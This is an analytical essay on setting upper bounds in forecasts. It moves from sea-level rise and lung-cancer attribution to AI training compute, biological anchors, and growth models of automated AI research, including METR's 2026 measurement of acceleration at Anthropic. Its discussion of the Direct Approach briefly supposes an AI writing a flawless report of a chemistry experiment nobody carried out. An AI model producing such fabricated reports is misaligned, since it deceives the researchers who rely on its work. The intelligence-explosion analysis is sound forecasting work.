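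They reached their best-known conclusion, that a total rise of more than two metres by 2100 is "physically untenable", by adding up high values for each source. They could not do the gate calculation for the whole world because much of the other ice is poorly mapped. They assumed that Greenland's glaciers would speed up tenfold within a decade, that two large Antarctic glaciers would match the record speed of 14.6 kilometres a year, and that other ice would respond on a similar scale. Including the expansion of warming seawater, the total was 2.008 metres. Milder assumptions gave about 0.8 metres.

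The paper describes its high values as judgements and says that a firm maximum could not be determined. It also considers it unlikely that the Ross and Filchner-Ronne ice shelves, which hold back most of the West Antarctic ice that rests below sea level, would disappear within a century. The paper therefore makes a strong case that Greenland alone will not add two metres to sea level by 2100, but a weaker case that the total rise will not exceed two metres. Pfeffer (2011), in *Land ice and sea level rise*, later wrote that the extrapolations scientists had used in place of full ice models gave only partial constraints and relied on assumptions that were not always clearly stated.

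Even an imperfect limit can save money. Raising the levees in California's Central Valley by 15 centimetres would cost more than $1 billion, according to Pfeffer and colleagues, and the cost increases steeply with height. A state that prepared for five metres of sea-level rise as a precaution would have much less to spend on anything else.

### What the known causes leave over

Sometimes a cause is too poorly understood for a calculation like this, but researchers know the total effect of all causes. *Bounding Poorly Characterized Risks* (Ha-Duong, Casman and Morgan, 2004) uses the total number of lung cancer deaths to set an upper bound on the number that could be due to little-studied pollutants. Starting from the total prevents an error that can occur when researchers estimate the deaths from each pollutant separately, which is that the estimates add up to more deaths than actually occurred.

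About 159,000 Americans died of lung cancer in 2000. From earlier studies, Ha-Duong and colleagues attributed 70–95% of such deaths to smoking, 2–21% to radon in homes and 1–5% to asbestos. They assumed that another 1.3% would have happened without any of these exposures. Diesel exhaust, arsenic, silica and all other suspected causes had to fit into what remained, which they calculated was at most 3.2% of deaths. They then checked a published estimate of 1,787 cancers a year from diesel. This was below 3% of annual lung cancer deaths, so the estimate was at least possible.

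Simple subtraction gives a much looser limit. If smoking, radon and asbestos were all at the low end of their ranges, they and the deaths among unexposed people would make up about 74% of the total, leaving 26% for everything else, about eight times the 3.2% limit. The 3.2% limit depends on how the paper's model treats deaths that could have had more than one cause, such as that of a smoker who lived in a house with radon, so anyone who rejects that treatment is left with the 26% limit.

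The remainder is also sensitive to errors in the estimates for the large causes. If the other pollutants really cause 6% of deaths, and an analyst attributes three percentage points too many to smoking, her estimate of the remainder will be half the true figure. Bounding by remainder therefore needs a trustworthy total and known causes that account for most of it. The glacier calculation avoids this problem, but it needs a bottleneck in the poorly understood process itself.

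AI rarely meets that condition. Suppose a government wants to know how much computing power a secret AI project could have. It could start with all the AI chips in the world and subtract those belonging to known users. But OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of global AI computing power in 2025, according to *AI scaling*, a running collection of findings from the research institute Epoch AI. The government would also have to account for Google, Meta and many smaller users before the remainder was small enough to rule out a large secret project.

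### Limits on training runs to 2030

The most obvious bottleneck in AI progress is the computation needed to train a model. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. In 2024 the largest training runs used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and were growing fourfold a year. Six more years at that rate would multiply their size by 4,096, to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* examined whether limits on electricity, chips and training data, or delays inside the computer system, would prevent a run of that size.

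The estimate for electricity shows how the conversion works. American data centres had a capacity of about 40 gigawatts (GW), which might grow to 90 GW by 2030. Uses other than AI would take about 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The largest AI company might have a third of that and devote 80% of it to one training run, which gives about 8 GW. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 6 GW. It would use 5,000 times the computation of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B training run but only some 200 times the power, because Epoch AI expected more efficient chips, a number format that needs less energy per operation, and longer runs.

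The institute varied these assumptions and did similar calculations for the other inputs.

| Input | Supply available to one run by 2030 | Largest run it allows (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across linked sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million, in units of Nvidia's H100 | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (pieces of words, or their equivalent in images and video) | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
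| Delays between steps | As many steps as fit into one run | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The existing trend leads to a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which Epoch AI concluded was likely to be feasible. That figure is not a ceiling, though people sometimes read it as one. Epoch AI conservatively assumed that power companies would build no more than they and independent analysts already forecast. This assumption is cautious when the claim is that growth can continue. Someone who claims that growth must stop has to allow for a crash construction programme, which could raise any limit based on those forecasts.

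Epoch AI's own figures suggest that a crash programme could raise training compute well above the supposed ceiling. Developers can build gas and solar plants in under two years, although connecting them to the grid often takes longer. The United States added a net 25 GW of gas capacity a year between 2000 and 2010. Power would add only about 40% to the cost of the chips in 2030. At the efficiency Epoch AI expected, a 100 GW training run could reach about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, fifteen times the ceiling.

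For chips, Epoch AI did calculate an upper bound. It assumed that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, would use all its most advanced production lines for AI chips until 2030. The largest training run could then reach between 10³⁰ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. This calculation resembles the one for Greenland's gates, except that the equivalent of a gate's width is a forecast of how many factories TSMC will build.

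The limit from communication delays is based on the speed of light. Suppose a developer trains a model in data centres on an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre. After each update of the model, the sites have to exchange results, which takes at least 0.11 seconds, so 300 days leave time for about 240 million updates. If each update can use 60 million tokens, the model can learn from about 10¹⁶ tokens, enough for a run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. The speed of light is fixed, but the limit also depends on the figure of 60 million, which is a guess based on rumours about GPT-4. If developers find that updates with more tokens work well, the limit rises.

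A training run needs electricity, chips, data and time, so a forecaster can set an upper bound on the run by finding a firm limit on any one of them. Predicting continued growth is harder because the forecaster has to show that all four will be available.

If 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP were a ceiling, training runs would reach it in early 2029, assuming that the largest run in mid-2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that runs grow fivefold a year. The ceiling is 400 times the size of that run, and log 400 / log 5 gives about 3.7 years of growth. Raising the ceiling tenfold, to the top of the range for linked sites, would add only 1.4 years, so at this growth rate even a large error in the ceiling changes the date little.

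Epoch AI returned to the subject in 2025 with *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind. It predicts that the largest models of 2030 will use about 1,000 times the computation of those of 2025. Epoch AI thought exponential growth would probably last until then, though a loss of investor confidence, strict regulation or shortages of chips and power could slow it, and automated AI research could change the course of development altogether. *Power demands of frontier AI training*, a study by Epoch AI and an electricity research institute, narrowed the power estimate for the largest training run in 2030 to between 4 and 16 GW.

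The 2025 report also includes figures that imply a firmer limit. Training runs were growing four- to fivefold a year, but the world's stock of AI computing power was growing only 2.3-fold. A single large run used about 2.5% of that stock. At these rates, the share would roughly double every year and pass 100%, an impossible level, early in 2031. Long before then, the developer would have to buy chips away from every competitor. If one company can devote at most 26% of the world's chips to a run, as Epoch AI estimated in 2024, the trend would have to end in early 2029. Longer runs would postpone the date somewhat, because each chip would do more computation per run.

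After that, training runs could grow only as fast as the supply of chips, unless they also became longer. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* predicts a sharper slowdown, with training computation growing three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. At that rate, it would take another 20 to 25 years to match the growth of the six or so years after ChatGPT's release.

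### From computation to capability

An upper bound on training computation would be useful to a power grid operator, but much less so to a security team that needs to know whether AI will stay below the level of a research group through 2029, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computation.

Forecasters usually account for these improvements by using effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, four years of progress multiply effective compute by 3⁴, or 81. If they become six times as efficient each year, the factor is 6⁴, or about 1,300. If training runs stopped growing in 2029, at 400 times their 2025 size, effective compute would still have grown about 32,000-fold at the lower rate and 520,000-fold at the higher one. It would then keep growing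 three- or sixfold a year, even without new data centres.

The difference between those rates affects the forecast more than most of the uncertainty about power does. After four years, the forecasts differ by a factor of 16, and the gap widens each year. To turn the limit on computation into a limit on effective compute, a forecaster would have to show how efficient algorithms can become. Human learning is some evidence that they could become much more efficient than they are now. The largest datasets known in 2024 held about 15 trillion tokens, which would take a person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, about 85,000 years to read. People become experts after reading far less, although they also learn from their senses and from acting in the world.

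A limit on chips might eventually slow algorithmic progress too, because developing new algorithms may require growing amounts of computation. Epoch AI cites some evidence for this dependence but calls it a key uncertainty. If the dependence is weak, capability could grow faster than computing power suggests. AI systems that find better algorithms themselves would make the question even harder to settle.

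A company can also do more with a trained model by running more copies of it, and this useful output can grow faster than the hardware. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Even a perfect forecast of effective compute would still have to be converted into a forecast of the ability to do research, and nobody has a formula for that. Pfeffer and colleagues had one for sea level, since they could convert gigatonnes of ice into millimetres of sea level by dividing by the area of the ocean. Epoch AI says it is unclear how much more scaling AGI would take, or whether it would also take new algorithms. It gives the example of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers were already letting models use more computation on each answer,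 but a new use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts, made this far more effective. The result was breakthroughs on several benchmarks, which a bound on computation would not have ruled out.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent reviewers challenge the core assumptions of forecasts based on computation, much as critics test climate models. Reviewers of an upper bound on progress should probably start with the algorithms, because the argument has rough estimates for power and chips but does not yet include any limit on algorithms.

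### An upper bound on the date

To put an upper bound on a milestone's date, a forecaster has to identify an amount of some resource that is enough to reach the milestone, rather than a bottleneck that prevents AI from reaching it. She also has to show that this amount will be available by a certain date and that somebody will use it.

Ajeya Cotra attempted the first step in her 2020 draft report on "biological anchors", written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Her most generous anchor was evolution, which produced human intelligence by blind trial and error over hundreds of millions of years. She estimated that the nervous systems of all the animals involved performed about 10⁴¹ FLOP. If a blind search can produce human intelligence with that much computation, engineers who can steer the search should need no more.

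This is a soft upper bound on the computation AI requires. A computer would also have to simulate an environment rich enough to reward intelligence, and that might take much more computation than simulating the nervous systems. Evolution may also have been lucky. Even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a million, everyone who wonders how hard it was to evolve will live on a planet where it did. In that case, a typical attempt using 10⁴¹ FLOP might fail.

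The second step is to turn the requirement into a date, which depends heavily on how long growth lasts. A run of 10⁴¹ FLOP is 200 trillion times larger than one of 5 × 10²⁶. If training runs kept growing fivefold a year from mid-2025, they would reach that size around the end of 2045. If their growth slowed to 2.3-fold a year after 2029, they would take until about 2061. Adding a threefold yearly gain from algorithms to the slower path would bring the date forward to about 2041. An upper bound on the date therefore requires a minimum amount of progress over decades, which nobody can guarantee. Even 2.3-fold growth would require an enormous industry by the 2050s.

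The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount one uses is no guide to the amount the other needs. He added that the computation AI requires depends on what researchers know, so a new method can change it greatly, and that earlier forecasts based on comparisons with biology had done badly. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy replied that he valued the anchors mainly as a rough upper bound and did not rely on them to pick a year. He took them as a reason to think that AI would probably not take longer than the most demanding anchors implied.

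Companies such as Anthropic now use AI to speed up their research, and the models they use were trained with many trillions of times less compute than the evolution anchor. Yudkowsky was therefore right that the anchor would be little help in predicting when AI would become useful for research. Karnofsky's upper bound still stands, because early progress cannot disprove it. But it has not really been tested, and anyone who planned around its date in 2021 would have been badly surprised by 2026.

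In 2023 Epoch AI proposed a bound based on AI itself, which it called the Direct Approach. A language model learns to predict text, and its average error has two parts. One part is the unpredictability of the text, which no model can remove. The other, call it r, is the gap between the model and a perfect predictor, measured in units of information called nats per token. Now imagine an ideal judge who reads a text by a human and tries to rule out that the model wrote it. Each token gives the judge r nats of evidence on average, so to be confident at odds of B to 1 the judge needs about this many tokens:

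ln(B) / r

For example, with r = 0.01 and odds of 10 to 1, the judge needs about 230 tokens, which is less than a page. The judge would need a full scientific paper of 10,000 tokens if r fell to about 0.00023. A model that good could write papers that an ideal judge could hardly tell from those of human scientists, which suggests that it could do much of the scientists' intellectual work.

Scaling laws, which describe how prediction error falls as training computation grows, then give the computation required. In an invented example where halving r takes 100 times more computation, going from 230 tokens to 10,000 takes about 5.4 halvings, and so around 80 billion times more computation. The result is an upper bound because human judges are less perceptive than an ideal one, and because a model may be able to do research without imitating scientists so closely, just as a calculator does arithmetic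 without making human mistakes.

The success of reasoning models fits this view, because they improved by practising on problems and not only by imitating people more closely. The premises are less secure, because the scaling law has to hold far beyond the sizes tested so far and the developer needs enough text to train on. A model could also write a convincing paper without making a discovery. For example, it could write a flawless report of a chemistry experiment that nobody had carried out, and a judge who saw only the text couldn't tell.

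With both the evolution anchor and the Direct Approach, the forecaster still has to assume that someone will build the system, so a ban or a loss of investment could delay it past either bound. An upper bound on progress is safer in this respect, because a deliberate slowdown can only make progress less likely to exceed it.

### Hard limits, conditional limits and high percentiles

Some limits are hard, meaning that they follow from arithmetic or well-tested laws of nature. A training run cannot use more chips than exist in the world, and pollutants cannot cause more lung cancer deaths than occur. Hard limits are usually too loose to be much help, so forecasters tighten them by adding premises about behaviour, such as how fast a glacier can flow or what share of chips one company can buy.

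The resulting limit holds as long as the model behind it is right, and a reader who knows the premises can watch for the one most likely to fail. An outlet glacier starting to move at 30 kilometres a year would be a warning sign for the Greenland calculation, as would new factories that TSMC had not planned for the chip limit.

A high percentile differs from an upper bound because it leaves some probability of higher values. Epoch AI's chart of its four constraints shows 80% intervals, so there is about a 10% chance that the true value for each constraint lies above the upper end of its interval. A planner who records 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP as "the maximum possible" is treating that 10% chance as zero.

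The difference is hard to see when an expert supplies the number. In *Bounding Analysis as an Inadequately Specified Methodology*, the epidemiologist Sander Greenland (2004) asked how to interpret the lung cancer study's claim that smoking caused at least 70% of deaths. If the researchers were completely certain of 70%, he asked why they had not chosen 75%, and if they were less than certain, how much less. He suspected that they chose 70% because it is a round number, and that they would have picked 67% or 75% in a society that counted in twelves.

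Casman, Ha-Duong and Morgan (2004), in *Response to Sander Greenland's Critique of Bounding Analysis*, answered that a bound is the highest or lowest value the expert believes possible, not a confidence interval. Its purpose is to get an answer of roughly the right size when the data are too poor for anything better. That purpose is reasonable, but two experts with identical beliefs could give different bounds, because one stops at values she considers very unlikely and the other at values she cannot imagine. Greenland is right that readers need to know which kind of limit a bound represents.

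The two-metre limit on sea-level rise has the same ambiguity. The researchers who proposed it called anything higher untenable, yet they built it from values they had judged to be high. If the sources of sea-level rise are independent, adding several high values gives a total more extreme than any of them, because the sources are unlikely all to be high at once. But the same warm ocean could speed up glaciers in Greenland and Antarctica together, which would make the total less extreme than if the sources were independent. Readers can ask a forecaster what would have to happen for the outcome to exceed such a number. If the forecaster can name a premise that would have to be false, the number is a conditional limit. If the only answer is bad luck, it is a percentile, and the forecaster should publish the probability with it.

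## Why automated AI research is hard to bound

Forecasters can estimate an upper limit on the size of training runs from power supply and chip production, but they have no comparable limit for algorithmic progress. If AI systems take over improving algorithms, each improvement may speed up the next. A small error in estimating the strength of this feedback can change a forecast from a decade of slow progress to runaway acceleration.

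### A growth equation without a ceiling

Let A stand for the level of AI software, with A = 1 today. At A = 2, software gets the same results from half the computation. Suppose that A grows at a yearly rate of

g₀ · A^s

where g₀ is today's rate and s is the strength of the feedback. A positive s means that each gain makes the next one easier to reach, because better AI researchers more than make up for harder problems. A negative s means that ideas get harder to find faster than AI helps. At s = 0 the two effects cancel and growth is exponential. The solution is

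A(t) = (1 − s·g₀·t)^(−1/s)

except at s = 0, where it is e^(g₀·t).

With g₀ = 1 a year, a thousandfold gain takes about 3.7 years if s is 0.2, 6.9 years if s is 0 and 14.9 years if s is −0.2.

| Years from now | A at s = −0.2 | A at s = 0 | A at s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 13 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | Infinite |

After one year, the three curves are so close that ordinary measurement error could hide the difference. After four years, the highest value is more than 160 times the lowest. At s = 0.2, the second thousandfold gain takes eleven months and the third takes less than three. A becomes infinite at the end of the fifth year, or in general after 1/(s·g₀) years. Economists call this an intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses the term more loosely,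 for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less.

Software can't become infinitely good, so the equation must stop working before the fifth year ends, but nothing in it determines when. A forecaster who could prove that s is no higher than 0 would have an upper bound, because A could then be at most 148 in five years. If she can only show that s is no higher than 0.2, she has no bound for that date. She may still have a median, since the middle of her distribution could lie at values of s that give finite answers. But if she allows any chance that s is 0.2 or more, her average forecast for year five has no finite value. To get an upper bound, she has to add a limit from outside the equation.

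### Returns to research

Economists have studied the same kind of feedback in other industries. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use a law that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, in which the growth rate of A is proportional to

I^λ / A^β

Here, I is the research input, such as the number of researchers. The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once. It is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work, so that doubling their number less than doubles the speed. The exponent β measures how quickly progress gets harder as A rises. The ratio r = λ/β is called the returns to research. If the input grows steadily for long enough, A eventually grows r times as fast. For example, if r is 0.5, 10% yearly growth in researchers eventually produces 5% yearly growth in A.

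Suppose that AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips. If doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run, the input I rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so s = λ − β. The feedback is positive exactly when r is above 1.

But r does not determine how strong the feedback is. In an invented example, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, so r is 1.5 and s is 0.2. Halving both exponents leaves r at 1.5 but cuts s to 0.1, and A becomes infinite after ten years instead of five. The simplest way to estimate the returns is to divide the growth rate of output by that of input, which gives r but not λ or β.

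Even r is hard to measure. Erdil and colleagues illustrate this with computer chess, where an analyst could count either the people who work on the leading chess programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a young field the narrow group often grows much faster because it starts from a small base, so an analyst who counts it will find lower returns. Either count could also miss the computing power used in experiments. Output is hard to measure too, because analysts usually have to infer efficiency from a model instead of observing it. Erdil and colleagues found that in many practical cases, no measure of research input explained progress significantly better than assuming that input made no difference.

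Progress can also jump. The chess program Stockfish became more efficient mostly in small steps between 2013 and 2024, but it made a large gain in 2020, when its developers introduced methods based on neural networks. Anyone who estimates r from that record has to decide whether to treat the jump as a normal part of research or as luck.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the study the most detailed work so far on the returns to software research. The paper concludes that these returns may be high enough for hyperbolic growth, the kind that a positive s produces, but that the evidence is inconclusive.

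The range is just as wide for AI itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) took r to be 1 because they estimated that research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms had each roughly tripled every year. They also list other estimates of efficiency growth. The values of r below combine each of those estimates with their figure for research effort. "Initial training" is the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text, before developers refine it.

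| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training of small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Initial training of the largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Initial training, 2024 estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All stages of development, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All stages of development, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

These values fall on both sides of 1, so we can't tell from them whether s is positive. The figure for research effort is also uncertain. Estimates of staff growth at the leading companies range from twofold to threefold a year, and Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on how much computing power the companies use to run AI researchers.

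### The compute bottleneck

The formula s = λ − β also assumes that research requires only thought. AI researchers need chips to run their experiments, and better software does not increase the supply of chips. If every promising idea needs a test that uses a lot of compute, a million AI researchers could spend most of their time waiting for the same machines. But they might also design much better experiments, or learn what they need from small models that take little compute to train.

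Which of these is right depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose research effort depends equally on labour and computing power, and AI multiplies labour by a thousand while computing power stays the same. If σ is 2, research effort rises about 266-fold. If σ is 0.5, it does not quite double, and adding more labour could never raise it beyond double.

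*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out what this means for growth. In terms of s, the result depends on σ. When σ is above 1, s eventually settles at λ − β, as before. When σ is exactly 1, only labour's share of λ counts. When σ is below 1, research effort hits a limit and s falls to −β. With λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 and labour's share at one half, s would be 0.2, −0.1 and −0.4 in these three cases. If g₀ is 1 and these values apply from the start, a thousandfold gain would take 3.7, 10 and 37 years. An explosion is still possible when σ is below 1, but only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, since a constant number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

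Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Computing power has become much cheaper relative to wages. If companies respond by using far more of it for each employee, computing power and labour are probably good substitutes. The estimate was 2.58, which would leave room for an explosion.

Larger models may need larger experiments, so they then replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest model. With this input, the same 27 observations gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The results differ because a single calculation became much cheaper relative to a researcher's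 time, while an experiment near the frontier became more expensive because the models grew so quickly.

The data are too weak to show which definition is better. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing power each company used for research, so they took OpenAI's 2024 ratio of research to training compute, which one press report put at 1:3, and applied it to every company in every year. This amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed, though that number is one of the inputs whose effect they wanted to estimate. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into experiments and 10% into final training runs. The two estimates may be based on different definitions of research and training, but 9:1 is far from 1:3. The staff numbers are also rough, because they include people who have nothing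 to do with research.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the pair's earlier findings inconclusive. They propose an experiment in which an AI company randomly varies how much labour and computing power each of its teams gets. This would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

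### A loop below its threshold

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the feedback was already strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating without more staff or chips. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. It requires that a 1% rise in A increases the absolute improvement per year by more than 1%. Subtracting 1 from the percentage increase in yearly improvement gives s, so their condition is met when s is positive.

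To measure capability they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single number. One can follow the loop around in three steps:

- A 2.7-fold improvement in algorithms raises the index by about 6.5 points.
- Each point makes research more productive, by a percentage that nobody has measured directly.
- More productive research improves the algorithms again, at a rate that depends on r.

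If r is 1, the loop sustains itself when each point raises total research effort by about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues thought the true figure was probably lower, because the engineers had very likely overstated the gain and labour was only one part of research effort. They concluded that the loop was not yet self-sustaining.

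A feedback loop below the threshold can still matter. At 9% per point, a 2.7-fold improvement in algorithms makes research about 1.75 times as productive, which in time yields a further 1.75-fold improvement in algorithms. Each later round adds less, but together the rounds turn the original 2.7-fold gain into roughly a tenfold one.

The conclusion also depends heavily on r. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, r is 2.1 and the threshold drops from 15% to about 7% a point, so an estimate of 9% would put the loop above it. If r is 0.8, the threshold is over 18%. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to rise, noting that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

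Other researchers have drawn larger conclusions from similar evidence. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old, he inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher could get done. He presented this as his own opinion and said others at METR disagreed.

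### METR's measurements inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic appeared on 5 November 2026, seven weeks after the paper by Cunningham and colleagues. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's researchers worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time employees. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

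The central measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations METR offered for this gap: Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

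The estimate also relies on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three that finished training between July and October. Without them, Zvi Mowshowitz writes in thezvi, one could argue that progress jumped once with Claude Mythos and then continued at its old pace. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

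METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it, but Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that none of these could explain why it had lasted. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, but Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasoning for that estimate.

Staff report much larger gains in their own productivity. Employees who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about twelve times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR had good reason to be cautious about these answers, because in a May review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) had found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and partly because people struggle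 to answer such questions accurately. If the new answers were right and nothing else had changed, a twelvefold rise in research labour would have only doubled the speed of progress, which implies a λ of about 0.3. Either the employees overestimated the help they got, or something other than labour was limiting the research.

METR looked for such bottlenecks and found no evidence of a major one in the next 12 months in algorithms, data, or the computing power for training and experiments. It had little confidence in this finding because its view changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. Anthropic redacted the analysis, according to thezvi. The finding also doesn't settle the dispute over σ, because a company that keeps adding chips may never notice a bottleneck that would appear quickly if its chip supply stopped growing.

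Even so, the results surprised many people who follow the subject closely. Cunningham and colleagues cite a pilot study by METR from August 2025 in which the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster an 8% chance, that growth in effective compute would accelerate threefold by 2029. Fourteen months later, METR would not have been surprised to learn that Anthropic was already improving its models at close to three times the old rate. The two measures differ, and Anthropic is only one company, but few forecasters expected so much acceleration so early.

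Anthropic has tied a policy to this kind of measurement, promising stronger safeguards once progress runs at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is a plausible cause. In the documents for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that Anthropic has already crossed it, and that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted text.

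Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised on 5 November that the company's own analysis would come "in the coming weeks" and explain where it stood against its policy, ETV Bharat reported. He defended the redactions, saying that details of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help competitors speed up too.

### What a speed-up reveals about s

Cotra's condition that the acceleration compounds amounts to assuming that s is positive. METR's measurement mainly shows that g₀ has risen, which does not establish this. Doubling g₀ halves every waiting time in the growth equation, whatever s is. The thousandfold gain would take 1.9 years instead of 3.7 at s = 0.2, and 7.5 instead of 14.9 at s = −0.2. That difference matters for setting a bound, but the order of the outcomes stays the same, and there is still no ceiling when s is positive.

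Estimating s requires knowing how the growth rate of A changes as A rises, but the index also rises when a company trains with more computing power. Across the industry, training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and algorithms have improved about threefold. Suppose those rates applied to Anthropic before October 2025, and that equal proportional gains in compute and in algorithms raise the index equally. If compute then kept growing at its old pace, algorithms would account for the whole speed-up, and would have improved about 3.1 times as fast as before, or roughly thirtyfold in a year instead of threefold.

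Feedback of constant strength describes the past year badly. If A had started the year growing at a threefold annual rate, and feedback alone had made it thirty times larger by the end, s would have to be about 0.86. A would then become infinite about three weeks later, a result that should not be taken as a forecast.

A more natural explanation is that AI became useful for research fairly suddenly. If a company goes from getting little help to getting a lot, its growth rate rises once, and afterwards s could be positive, zero or negative. Rodriguez says the line through Anthropic's scores suddenly becomes about twice as steep around October 2025. That looks more like a single jump than compounding, which would make the line steeper every month. METR also thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025.

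In the equation, s describes what happens when the number of people and chips stays the same, but these have changed. For example, OpenAI increased the share of its research compute used for AI coding 100-fold. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. Moving compute to AI researchers speeds up progress even if the AI does not improve, but only until the company has no more to move. Part of any measured speed-up could therefore come from a change that companies can't repeat.

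More data from the index would help only slowly in estimating s. Suppose software now gains in one year what it gains in three years in the table above, while training compute grows about 4.5-fold. Compared with s = 0, the index would rise 35% more in the coming year if s is 0.2 and 14% less if s is −0.2. METR's interval for the past year runs from 21% below its central estimate to 47% above it, so either difference could be measurement error. The difference would be clear by the end of the second year, because at s = 0.2 the equation would already give an infinite value. An agency that waited for the index to settle the question could therefore find out only after the acceleration it was worried about had happened.

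Companies could find out sooner with better data. Cunningham and colleagues say that arguably the most important measurement in the field is to estimate the strength of the loop and extrapolate when it might pass the threshold. They ask companies to publish how their research spending divides between staff, experiments and AI researchers, and what share of technical advances AI produces. With such figures, an analyst could correct for the extra chips and people, but would need data from several generations of models, since one generation gives only one value of the growth rate.

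METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear goals and answers that are easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress might speed up on such "narrow" capabilities, including optimising algorithms, without speeding up on the broader ones that matter for most of the economy. The narrow loop could then have a positive s, and a milestone such as automating all white-collar work could still come no sooner than a steady trend suggests.

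### Where a ceiling could come from

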